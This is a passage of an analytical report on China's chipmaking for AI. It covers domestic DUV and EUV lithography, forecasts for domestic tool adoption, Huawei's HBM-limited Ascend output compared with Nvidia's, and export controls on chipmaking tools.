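The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported on 27 July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion machines, a first for China. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. A day later, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported that a source had identified the company to Reuters as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, founded in 2023 with about $1 billion of capital. Aishengna took in engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's oldest scanner maker, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with ties to Huawei.

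Potkin wrote that SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT should receive the first machines later in the year. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered five and that fabs were testing them. The two reports differ on timing, but on either account the machines have not yet been shown to work in production.

SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng lithography machine since September 2025. It can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure and might reach 7 nm with multipatterning. The Financial Times compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from about 2008. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's largest foundry testing first domestic immersion DUV lithography tool*, SMIC was probably still printing its first patterns and hadn't yet put the machine into its production flow. The reported plan was to use domestic scanners in production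 from 2027.

Aishengna hasn't published the two numbers that matter most, its machine's throughput and its overlay (the error in lining up one pattern with the one below). ASML's best immersion machines have an overlay of 2.5 nm and a rated throughput of 330 wafers an hour. The only comparable Chinese specification is the 15 nm overlay of an older, non-immersion SMEE machine that the government ordered in December 2025. That is nearly half the distance between the finest wires on SMIC's N+3 chips, although Aishengna's machine should be much more accurate.

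Raaijmakers (2026), in *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, doubts that the first five machines are more than working prototypes. Immersion is difficult because the wafer has to move quickly under a thin layer of water. Bubbles form, and tiny drops stay behind on the silicon and spoil the pattern. The first wafers that ASML exposed on its immersion prototypes had more than 30,000 defects, which took years to eliminate. Raaijmakers thinks a Chinese machine probably processes only "a handful of wafers per hour", when it would need to process about 100 to be commercially viable.

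Even a fast Chinese scanner would have to work alongside ASML's. A fab prints different layers on different machines, so the machines' small distortions have to match. Matching them takes years of calibration, which Raaijmakers says is one reason Japan's Nikon never won much of the market from ASML, despite selling cheaper machines that were at least as capable.

Dependence on foreign parts is another weakness. Van Gerven (2025), in *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*, reports that most of the Yuliangsheng machine's components were Chinese but some came from abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that Aishengna imports many of its critical parts from Japan and can make only five machines in 2026 because deliveries are late. A fourfold increase in 2027 would require those suppliers to deliver faster or Chinese companies to replace them.

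Foreign lithography technology will be hard for China to replace. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese maker of the lasers used in scanners, has a prototype 193 nm laser for 65 nm and 90 nm-class machines, generations behind what a 28 nm immersion scanner requires. ASML gets its optics from the German company Zeiss, which has supplied it since 1983. China is also behind in the equipment and materials used alongside the scanner. Shenyang Kingsemi's coater tracks have reached the 28 nm class. The chairman of Xuzhou B&C, which makes light-sensitive coatings, said China was five years away from mass-producing its most advanced ones.

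Chinese announcements of this kind warrant caution. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that local governments and companies exaggerate their progress to win money and recognition from Beijing. SMEE has claimed to be mass-producing a 10 nm-capable immersion scanner, but Bits&Chips' *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* found no specifications in the report of this claim. The Aishengna news is somewhat more credible because it came from anonymous sources, not from a company or ministry announcing its own success.

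### What 20 machines could add

The scanner formula from the second section gives a rough estimate of how many wafers 20 Chinese machines might process. The table assumes that the machines run 90 percent of the time, that each 7 nm-class wafer needs 34 passes, and that the machines are accurate enough for the work.

| Performance | Wafers per hour | 7 nm-class wafers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to ASML's NXT:1980Di | 275 | 106,000 |
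| Half as fast | 138 | 53,000 |
| Raaijmakers' commercial minimum | 100 | 39,000 |
| A handful of wafers an hour | 5 | 1,900 |

Aishengna's 20 machines could support more than twice China's estimated advanced capacity in 2026 if they ran as fast as ASML's, but they would hardly make any difference at the speed Raaijmakers expects. The number of machines is therefore not very informative until someone publishes a throughput figure. ASML plans to make about 170 immersion machines in 2027, 30 percent more than in 2026. Aishengna's 20 would be about 12 percent of that number but probably a much smaller share of the printing capacity.

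Aishengna would make the 20 machines over 2027, and a fab might then need a year or more to qualify each one. JP Morgan's analysts pointed out that making a few machines is very different from making ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Fabs will probably use them first for 28 nm chips, where mistakes cost less.

Chinese-made scanners could still help advanced production indirectly. SMIC's most advanced fabs can't freely buy ASML machines but can legally use Chinese ones, and a Chinese scanner on an older line could free an imported one for 7 nm work. Since China seems to have more imported scanners than its advanced fabs need, the Chinese ones mainly protect against losing access to foreign machines or maintenance. They also have an assured market, because since the end of 2025 Beijing has required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity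 from Chinese suppliers.

### The EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. The machine produces EUV light but hasn't made a chip. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and relied on former ASML employees. Sources in the project told Reuters the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without those employees. Huawei reportedly coordinates the programme, and more than 3,000 researchers reportedly work on it.

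The Chinese government wants working chips from the country's EUV prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic, according to TrendForce's *“China’s ASML” by 2030?* (2026). Producing them would be an important step, but it wouldn't mean that China could use EUV for volume production. TSMC and Samsung first used ASML's EUV machines in commercial production in 2019, more than a decade after ASML shipped its first demonstration models.

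China's EUV light sources still fall well short of what commercial production needs. A group led by Lin Nan, who used to work at ASML, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source would need about 5.5 percent. A second group, at Harbin Institute of Technology, uses an electrical discharge and has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with around 600 watts from ASML's production sources. A weaker source makes each exposure take longer, so it would slow the whole machine even if everything else worked.

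The light source is only one part of an EUV machine. ASML's EUV machines each have more than 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers. In an article in early 2026, leaders of Chinese chip and equipment companies said China had made breakthroughs in EUV lasers, optics and wafer stages but still had trouble combining them. They called for a national effort by 2030 to create a Chinese equivalent of ASML.

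### Forecasts of domestic lithography

In June 2026, the AI Futures Project and a publication called The Substrate forecast when Chinese fabs would use domestic machines for large-scale commercial production. The two milestones were immersion DUV machines making 7 nm chips and EUV machines making chips at 5 nm or better. A prototype or a few good wafers would not count for either.

The estimates come from two methods, each of which gives an early date and a late one. The first takes the time the world's chip industry needed to develop each technology and adds it to the year China started. The second matches China's best current machine to an old ASML machine and assumes that China will need as long as ASML did to get from there to commercial production.

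| Milestone | Historical period | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry history | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018 | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV, industry history | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine in 1991 to 2018 | SMEE's first DUV machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV, matching machines | 8 years, from ASML's 2007 machines to the NXT:1980Di in 2015 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
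| 7 nm DUV, matching machines | 11 years, from 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018 | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry history | 23 years, from an American-led research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020 | The "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry history | The same 23 years | Huawei's entry into the effort, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, matching machines | 12 years, from an ASML demonstration machine in 2008 to 2020 | The Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
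| 5 nm EUV, matching machines | 14 years, from an ASML demonstration machine in 2006 to 2020 | The Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

The DUV dates centre on about 2035, and the EUV dates range from the late 2030s into the 2040s. The forecasters call these dates base rates, or starting points to adjust for other evidence, and say that anyone predicting either milestone in the 2020s needs a strong reason.

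The July news doesn't change the DUV dates much. The forecast was already based on reports that Yuliangsheng aimed for mass production in 2027, and on the expectation that its machine would resemble ASML's NXT:1950i. ASML shipped the 1950i in 2009, six years before the 1980Di and nine years before TSMC's 7 nm production. Adding those gaps to 2027 gives 2033 to 2036, the range in the table.

The forecast has several weaknesses. It depends almost entirely on one company's history, and its results shift with the choice of starting point. If the 2025 prototype was as good as the 1950i, matching it to that machine would give a range of 2031 to 2034. If it was closer to ASML's first immersion machine, from 2004, the range would be 2036 to 2039. The Chinese machine has no published specifications, so it's hard to say which comparison is better. The forecasters also acknowledge that SMEE began almost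 from scratch, whereas ASML grew out of an existing project at the Dutch electronics company Philips.

A more serious problem is that ASML's timeline partly reflects when its customers wanted better machines. TSMC couldn't make 7 nm chips in 2012 because the industry hadn't yet developed the transistors and processes for them. SMIC already has a 7 nm-class process that works on imported scanners, so a Chinese scanner maker has a known target and a customer that can test its machines against it. This is a good reason to put the DUV date somewhat earlier than 2035.

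The AI Futures Project discusses other reasons why China could move faster. China can avoid ASML's dead ends, such as using xenon instead of tin to make EUV light, and it can hire ASML's engineers or steal the company's designs. China's third national chip investment fund has $48 billion, and lithography is among its targets. AI could also speed up the work by writing control software and improving simulations, though testing on real wafers would still take time.

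Other factors could slow China down. ASML developed its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, then the world's best chipmakers and investors in ASML. Chinese chipmakers have less experience and would usually rather buy from ASML if they could. SMEE first built a 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold almost none. Export controls on other advanced tools could also make it harder to test a new scanner on difficult processes.

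Other forecasters disagree mostly about DUV. UBS expects Chinese companies to make DUV machines in volume within two to five years and considers domestic EUV unlikely within a decade. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones. ASML's chief executive suggested in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. At the same pace, China would match ASML's 2024 technology between 2034 and 2039.

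Much of this disagreement comes from what each forecast counts. Aishengna could make dozens of 28 nm-class machines a year by 2030, as UBS's view would allow, even if Chinese fabs still used ASML's machines for 7 nm chips until 2035. Patel's EUV prediction is also compatible with the AI Futures Project's dates, because ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019.

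In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese scanner makers hadn't made significant progress and posed no competitive threat, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Fouquet knows the technology very well, but he also has to reassure shareholders, who saw ASML's shares drop 8 percent on the July news.

None of these forecasts has China reaching commercial EUV production by 2031, so a projection to that year can reasonably assume none. For DUV, a reasonable central assumption is that domestic machines are used mostly on 28 nm and older lines until about 2030, with some 7 nm-class use at the very end of the period. An earlier breakthrough would raise wafer output only modestly if China could still use its imported machines.

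### Etching, deposition and inspection

Chinese companies have done much better with other chip-making tools than with lithography machines. Domestic suppliers won 35 percent of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10 percent three years earlier and above the government's target of 30 percent, according to industry-association figures in Tom's Hardware. Their share was more than 40 percent in etching and thin-film deposition, 25 percent in metrology and 18 percent in lithography. Most of the lithography machines were for packaging or much older chips.

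Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, became the world's fifth-largest by sales in 2025, ahead of the American inspection specialist KLA. SiCarrier showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, metrology and testing at a trade fair in March 2025.

This progress should help with multipatterning. But the shares cover purchases by all Chinese fabs, most of which make older chips, so they don't show how many domestic tools SMIC uses on N+3. Inspection may be a bigger problem than etching, since fabs still buy three-quarters of their metrology tools from abroad.

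Foreign companies still supplied most of China's chip-making equipment in 2024. The five toolmakers that the House committee investigated took in $38 billion from China that year, including servicing. China spent $49.5 billion in total on wafer-fab equipment, so the five probably supplied well over half of the equipment.

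## From wafers to AI compute: memory, packaging and chip performance

A TSMC wafer made into Nvidia chips in 2026 provides about 71 H100-equivalents of compute, while an SMIC wafer made into Ascend 950s provides about 13. These figures follow from the earlier estimates that Nvidia needs roughly 27,000 wafers a month to produce its 23 million H100-equivalents that year, and that an SMIC wafer has enough working dies for about 25 Ascend 950s, each with half the rated speed of an H100.

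The two sides also use different shares of their capacity for AI. On the central estimates for the end of 2026, US-aligned producers have about 21 times China's capacity at the 7 nm class and better. Nvidia uses less than 3 percent of the US-aligned capacity, while Huawei's Ascend 950 uses about 8 percent of China's, so Nvidia uses about eight times as many wafers as Huawei. Nvidia also gets more compute from each wafer, which widens the gap in total compute to about 43 to 1. Epoch AI's estimate of 26 to 1 is lower because Huawei also made chips this year from stockpiled parts.

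Total compute is the number of chips times the performance of each. The number of chips depends on the scarcest input, whether that is processor dies, HBM or packaging capacity. In its model of Huawei and Nvidia, Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the scarcest. If processor dies or packaging ran short first, its figures for Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be upper limits.

### Huawei's memory in 2026

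Epoch AI reached its figure of 1.5 million Ascends by adding up the HBM that Huawei could get from each source. The largest source was foreign HBM, which Patel and colleagues estimated at 13 million stacks, including 11.4 million from Samsung. Samsung shipped about 7 million of those in December 2024, after Washington announced HBM controls and before they took full effect.

Epoch AI estimates how much of this stock Huawei still had at the start of 2026:

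1. Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks. At 16 GB each, that was 166 million GB.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with 128 GB each. If a fifth of the packages failed, this used 122 million GB.
3. The remaining 45 million GB is enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same packaging losses.

Smuggled memory may have saved enough of the stockpile in 2025 for another 150,000 chips, which brings the total to 430,000.

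Huawei seems to have designed the Ascend 950 around the shortage. Its two versions have the same processor dies but different memory. The 950DT uses HBM and can move 4 TB of data a second. The 950PR moves 1.6 TB a second and probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones and laptops. Huawei calls this memory HBM, according to Tom's Hardware, but in a purported photograph of the 950PR it sits too far from the processor to be HBM.

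The slower chip is meant for prefill, the stage in which an AI model reads a prompt. Slow memory matters less here because the processor does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It matters more in decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters repeatedly. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that LPDDR was unsuitable for leading language models or for running them on a large scale. If they are right, half of Huawei's 2026 chips are less useful than their rated speed suggests.

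| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

*Huawei's output in 2026. The units are Epoch AI's median estimates. The compute in each row is inferred from its total and the 950's rated speed.*

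The 910C accounts for 29 percent of these chips but 39 percent of their compute. Epoch AI expects the stockpile used to make it to run out this year, so Huawei will have to replace that compute before its total output can grow.

### CXMT's wafers and yields

CXMT is the main source of Chinese HBM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT had capacity for 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, when HBM would take up only a fifth of CXMT's total capacity.

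CXMT has good reasons to hold back on HBM. Ordinary memory gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer and a better profit margin. Its listing prospectus doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the share to rise partly because they assume Beijing will push for it. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) puts the figure twice as high, at about 60,000 wafers a month moving to HBM. But it is a blog post, and more recent reports of CXMT's low HBM output fit the lower estimate better.

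Epoch AI bases its model on Wang and colleagues' figures. If capacity rises steadily between year-ends and the five-month delay mentioned earlier applies, chips finished in 2026 use about 106,000 CXMT wafers, rising to about 385,000 in 2027 and 726,000 in 2028.

Huawei has to share this memory with Cambricon, Alibaba and other designers. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70 percent in 2027 and 65 percent in 2028. It also assumes that XMC, a smaller memory maker, produces a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Together, these would give Huawei the output of about 90,000 memory wafers in 2026, which Epoch AI expects to be enough for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. Each memory wafer therefore holds enough memory for fewer than three chips. A processor wafer yields about 25 chips, so Huawei needs around nine memory wafers for every processor wafer.

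Low yields are a large part of the reason. An HBM stack contains eight or more memory dies, joined by vertical wires that run through the silicon. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35 percent of the dies CXMT makes for eight-layer HBM3 are usable and that 70 percent of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25 percent. If every layer carries the same risk, 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent.

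Recent news is consistent with these estimates. Reuters reported in October 2026 that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, within two months (*China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). CXMT's yield was 20 to 30 percent, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and its HBM3E performed closer to HBM3 in tests. Chinese chip designers still want it because they are short of memory. Huawei, Cambricon and two others have raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs have increased.

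Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may therefore be too high for 2026. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. But even if Huawei made none of these chips, its total compute would fall only from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

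Foreign memory will still matter in 2027. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei has told some customers its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find their own supply. A broker quoted there said the price of one HBM3E unit in China had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year.

### Output on Chinese HBM alone

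To estimate what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, Epoch AI also models its output using HBM from only CXMT and XMC. In 2026, Huawei would produce the 240,000 chips in the third row of the table, or about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's compute. In 2028, its output would rise to just under 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

This case leaves out the 950PR, whose memory is probably also Chinese, so it doesn't cover everything China could make by itself. Including the 750,000 950PRs would raise Huawei's domestic output in 2026 to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 2 percent of Nvidia's. Huawei's published roadmap has no more chips like the 950PR, but Huawei could change the roadmap if HBM stays scarce.

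Epoch AI then divides the gap into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the compute it gets from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per GB of HBM | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
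| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its current size in two years, but the compute gap only halves because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte also grows because of Huawei's design choices. The Ascend 960 has twice the arithmetic speed of the 950DT, but its 288 GB of memory is three times that of the 96 GB version Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so it has a third less compute per gigabyte. If the 960 had 192 GB, Huawei could make 50 percent more of them from the same memory supply.

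The gap is smaller in memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory. The total bandwidth of the chips Huawei produces with Chinese HBM is 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028. Bandwidth is the better measure for decode, so China's share of arithmetic may somewhat understate its position in running AI models.

Even the 1 percent figure depends on much better memory yields. One million Ascend 960s would need 288 million GB of working memory from about 545,000 wafers, on the assumptions above. That is roughly 530 GB per wafer, twice as much as in 2026. Denser memory dies could provide some of the increase, but most of it would probably have to come from better yields at CXMT, which were still between 20 and 30 percent in October. Nvidia's figure for 2028 depends on the Rubin Ultra, whose memory could be anywhere from 192 GB to 1 TB per chip. Epoch AI assumes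 256 GB. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia's lead is more than 20 times.

In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China has capacity for 2 million memory wafers a month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and uses 30 percent of it for HBM. That would be 18 times its HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is expected to produce in 2028. The percentage would probably be lower relative to Nvidia's 2030 output, since Nvidia is likely to increase production after 2028.

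Epoch AI calls this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. It assumes that Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications, and that the chip is twice as fast as the 970 and has 384 GB of memory. Forecasts of memory production capacity have also changed quickly. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to reach 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, but by June 2026 it expected 500,000 by the end of 2028.

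### Density, packages and chip roadmaps

Nvidia's B300, a current flagship, can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second (13.5 petaflops) with 4-bit numbers. That is 6.75 times as many as Huawei's Ascend 950, which can do 2 petaflops. The B300 has about twice as much processor silicon, split between two dies, each near the largest size a lithography machine can print. The remaining factor of about 3.4 comes from denser transistors, higher power and better circuit design.

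TSMC's advantage in transistor density is about to grow. Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, uses TSMC's N3P process, which fits about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 113 million for SMIC's N+3. SMIC's N+4 would improve on N+3 by about 20 percent, but by then Nvidia expects to be using TSMC's A16. Epoch AI thinks TSMC's best process will be about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

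The Ascend 950 is about 36 percent slower than the 910C it replaces, but it has 40 percent less processor silicon, so it is slightly faster per square millimetre. The reduction in silicon can therefore account for the whole drop in speed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the drop as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling and that TSMC had made most or all of the 910C's dies. McGuire may be right that SMIC was struggling, since Huawei probably chose the smaller dies because of SMIC's yields.

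Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the specifications Huawei announced in September 2025.

| Year | Huawei | Petaflops (4-bit) | Bandwidth, TB/s | Nvidia | Petaflops (4-bit) | Bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 | B300 | 13.5 | 8 |
| 2027 | Ascend 960 | 4 | 9.6 | Rubin | 35 | 22 |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | 8 | 14.4 | Rubin Ultra | about 38 | about 31 |

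*Rated performance per chip. The Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's estimates.*

Both Epoch AI and McGuire expected Nvidia's lead per chip to reach about 17 times in 2027, because Rubin would be competing with the 950 for most of the year. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) reports that Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027. Against the 960, Rubin's lead is just under nine times. But the earlier launch won't add much to total compute while memory is the limit, because the 960DT uses so much of it. Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu has said that production can't meet even Chinese demand, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN (2026).

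The 970 is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950. If N+4 provides 20 percent more density, the remaining factor of 3.3 has to come from more silicon in each package or from better design. Larger packages make each chip faster, but they don't get more compute out of a wafer, because a chip with three times as much silicon uses three times as much of SMIC's output.

Larger packages are also harder to make. If a package has an 80 percent chance of working and every part carries the same risk, a package with twice as many parts would work only 64 percent of the time. When a larger package fails, it also wastes more good dies and memory. TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, CoWoS, can hold 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die in 2026, and TSMC plans to raise that to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

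Analysts disagree about how good China is at packaging. Epoch AI counts it as a relative strength, because Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have done it for decades and can still import many of the tools. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) lists CoWoS-type packaging, along with HBM and advanced processors, among the technologies to which China's access is "severely constrained". Both may be right, because experience with ordinary packages doesn't guarantee high yields on very large ones. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that combining smaller dies with advanced packaging could give China reasonable yields and large volumes. Elsewhere, TechInsights was less hopeful about N+3 AI chips. None of these sources gives China's packaging capacity in units, so it's hard to tell how close packaging is to limiting China's AI chip output.

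### LogicFolding

Huawei hopes to exceed SMIC's density limit with LogicFolding, its method of stacking processor dies. Its 2026 phone processor is the first to use the method, but only for part of the chip. Huawei reports 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power and a 13 percent higher top speed. The power saving and the speed gain come from different settings, so a phone can't have both at once.

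Besides increasing density, stacking lets some signals travel a short distance between layers instead of along a long wire across the die, which saves time and energy. Huawei also hopes to put memory directly above or below the processor. In today's AI chips, data enters and leaves through the edges of the die. Doubling a die's length and width gives it four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge, so its capacity for arithmetic grows faster than its data supply. With memory above or below the processor, connections could cover the whole face of the die, and their number would grow as fast as the capacity for arithmetic.

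The method relies on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly, without solder. YMTC, a Chinese maker of storage chips, already uses hybrid bonding in volume, but storage chips run cool and tolerate defects. Heat is much harder to remove from a stack, and an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone processor.

Defects are another problem with large dies. If Huawei bonds whole wafers together, it can't leave out the bad dies, and a stack works only if both layers do. At the 0.26 defects per square centimetre used earlier, about half of two-layer phone chips would work, compared with 12 percent of stacks made from 400 mm² dies and about 1 percent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, but Huawei would have to place each die separately and very precisely.

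Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an Ascend chip until the 990 in 2030. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's roadmap for phone chips goes from 238 million transistors per square millimetre in 2026 to 292 million in 2030, then jumps to 400 million in 2031, but Ahmad and Wagner gave 295 million for 2031. Two layers of SMIC's current process could reach only about 310 million by Huawei's count, so reaching 400 million would need a third layer or a denser process.

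Nvidia will probably stack processor dies before Huawei does. Its Feynman chip, due in 2028, will reportedly use stacked dies made on A16. Two such layers would hold more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, nearly four times as many as a single layer of N+4. LogicFolding could greatly improve Huawei's chips after 2030, but it is unlikely to add much to Huawei's compute output by 2031.

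### Other designers and real performance

Epoch AI's ratio compares two companies, not national industries, and leaves out Google, Amazon, AMD and others on the US-aligned side. The model assumes that Nvidia uses 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026. The US-aligned total would be about 44 million H100-equivalents if the other users got as much compute from each gigabyte as Nvidia does, and about 34 million if they got half as much.

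On the Chinese side, the model leaves out Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller designers. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of China's AI compute production at about 80 percent, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million. The gap between the two industries would then be between 30 to 1 and 40 to 1, compared with 26 to 1 for Nvidia and Huawei alone. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's share of HBM to fall to 44 percent by 2028, so a comparison limited to Nvidia will miss even more.

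McGuire's separate model gives similar results for Nvidia and Huawei. McGuire assumes that Nvidia makes 6.75 million chips in 2026. If Huawei makes 1 million, its compute is under 3 percent of Nvidia's that year and 1 percent in 2027. If it makes 2 million, the figures are 4 percent and 2 percent. The agreement is reassuring, but the two models are not fully independent because both take chip speeds from the companies' own roadmaps.

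Rated speed probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100, whereas its rating implies about 80 percent. If every Ascend fell short by that much, Huawei's total would drop from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 670,000, and Nvidia's lead would grow from 26 times to about 34 times. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends and went back to Nvidia chips when it couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers helping.

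Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its largest 2026 system links up to 8,192 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72 processors. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because every chip in Nvidia's rack can communicate with every other at full speed, while distant chips in Huawei's system share slower links. Larger systems may help Huawei use its chips better, but they don't increase the number it can make. Huawei has already cut the planned size of its next system from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts cited by SETN attribute to shortages of production capacity and HBM.

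### When SMIC's wafers could become the limit again

Extra memory helps Huawei only as long as SMIC makes enough processor dies to use it. An SMIC wafer provides about 13 H100-equivalents when made into Ascend 950s, or about 10 if a fifth of the packages fail. At the lower defect density SemiAnalysis uses, it provides about 17. The table applies these figures to Epoch AI's scenarios and, for 2030, adds 20 percent for the denser N+4 process.

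| Scenario | Huawei's compute, H100-equivalents | SMIC wafers per month, at 0.26 defects per cm² | SMIC wafers per month, at 0.14 defects per cm² | China's central capacity at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 1 million | 8,000 | 5,000 | 75,000 |
| 2028, Nvidia's compute per GB | 9 million | 75,000 | 44,000 | 75,000 |
| 2028, ten times as much smuggled HBM | 11 million | 92,000 | 54,000 | 75,000 |
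| 2030, optimistic memory growth | 12–18 million | 83,000–125,000 | 50,000–75,000 | 120,000 |

If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, memory remains the limit on its AI chip output through 2028 by a wide margin. Huawei would need only about a tenth of China's 7 nm-class wafers, so doubling SMIC's capacity would hardly change the number of AI chips Huawei could make.

The second row assumes that Huawei matches Nvidia's compute per gigabyte by fitting much less memory to each processor. Huawei would then need most or all of China's advanced wafers, which are also used for phone chips and other designers' chips. Wafer supply would also limit what Huawei could gain from large-scale memory smuggling. Epoch AI included the smuggling scenario to show that even ten times Huawei's domestic supply would raise its output to only 11 percent of Nvidia's, and SMIC might not be able to make enough dies for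 that. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at Epoch AI's conservative price of $15 per gigabyte. If the $4,000 unit in Stan's report is a single stack of 24 or 36 GB, the current price is over $100 per gigabyte.

Wafers are most likely to run short again in the optimistic case for 2030. If China expands its HBM production that quickly, Huawei alone would need between two-fifths and all of the central estimate of the country's wafer capacity. Better chip designs would lower these figures, while low yields on N+4 would raise them. Until about 2029, CXMT's progress with HBM will probably be a better indicator of China's AI compute than SMIC's wafer count. After that, the wafer count could matter just as much.

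## Export controls on chipmaking tools and what they could change

Chinese fabs bought about two-thirds of their new equipment from foreign companies in 2025, and the scanners that print their advanced chips come from abroad. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cut off much of this supply. China already has many more scanners than its advanced fabs need, so the bill would probably affect output before 2031 mainly by limiting servicing and memory tools.

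### What each country restricts today

The three main supplier countries, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, have different lists of restricted machines, different definitions of which customers are restricted and different rules on maintenance. American suppliers generally face the strictest limits, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
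|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | Advanced lithography, etching, deposition, testing and measuring tools | No EUV sales; licences for immersion DUV | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
| Customers | Any Chinese fab making advanced chips, plus SMIC, CXMT and the storage-chip maker YMTC | Mostly case by case | Mostly case by case |
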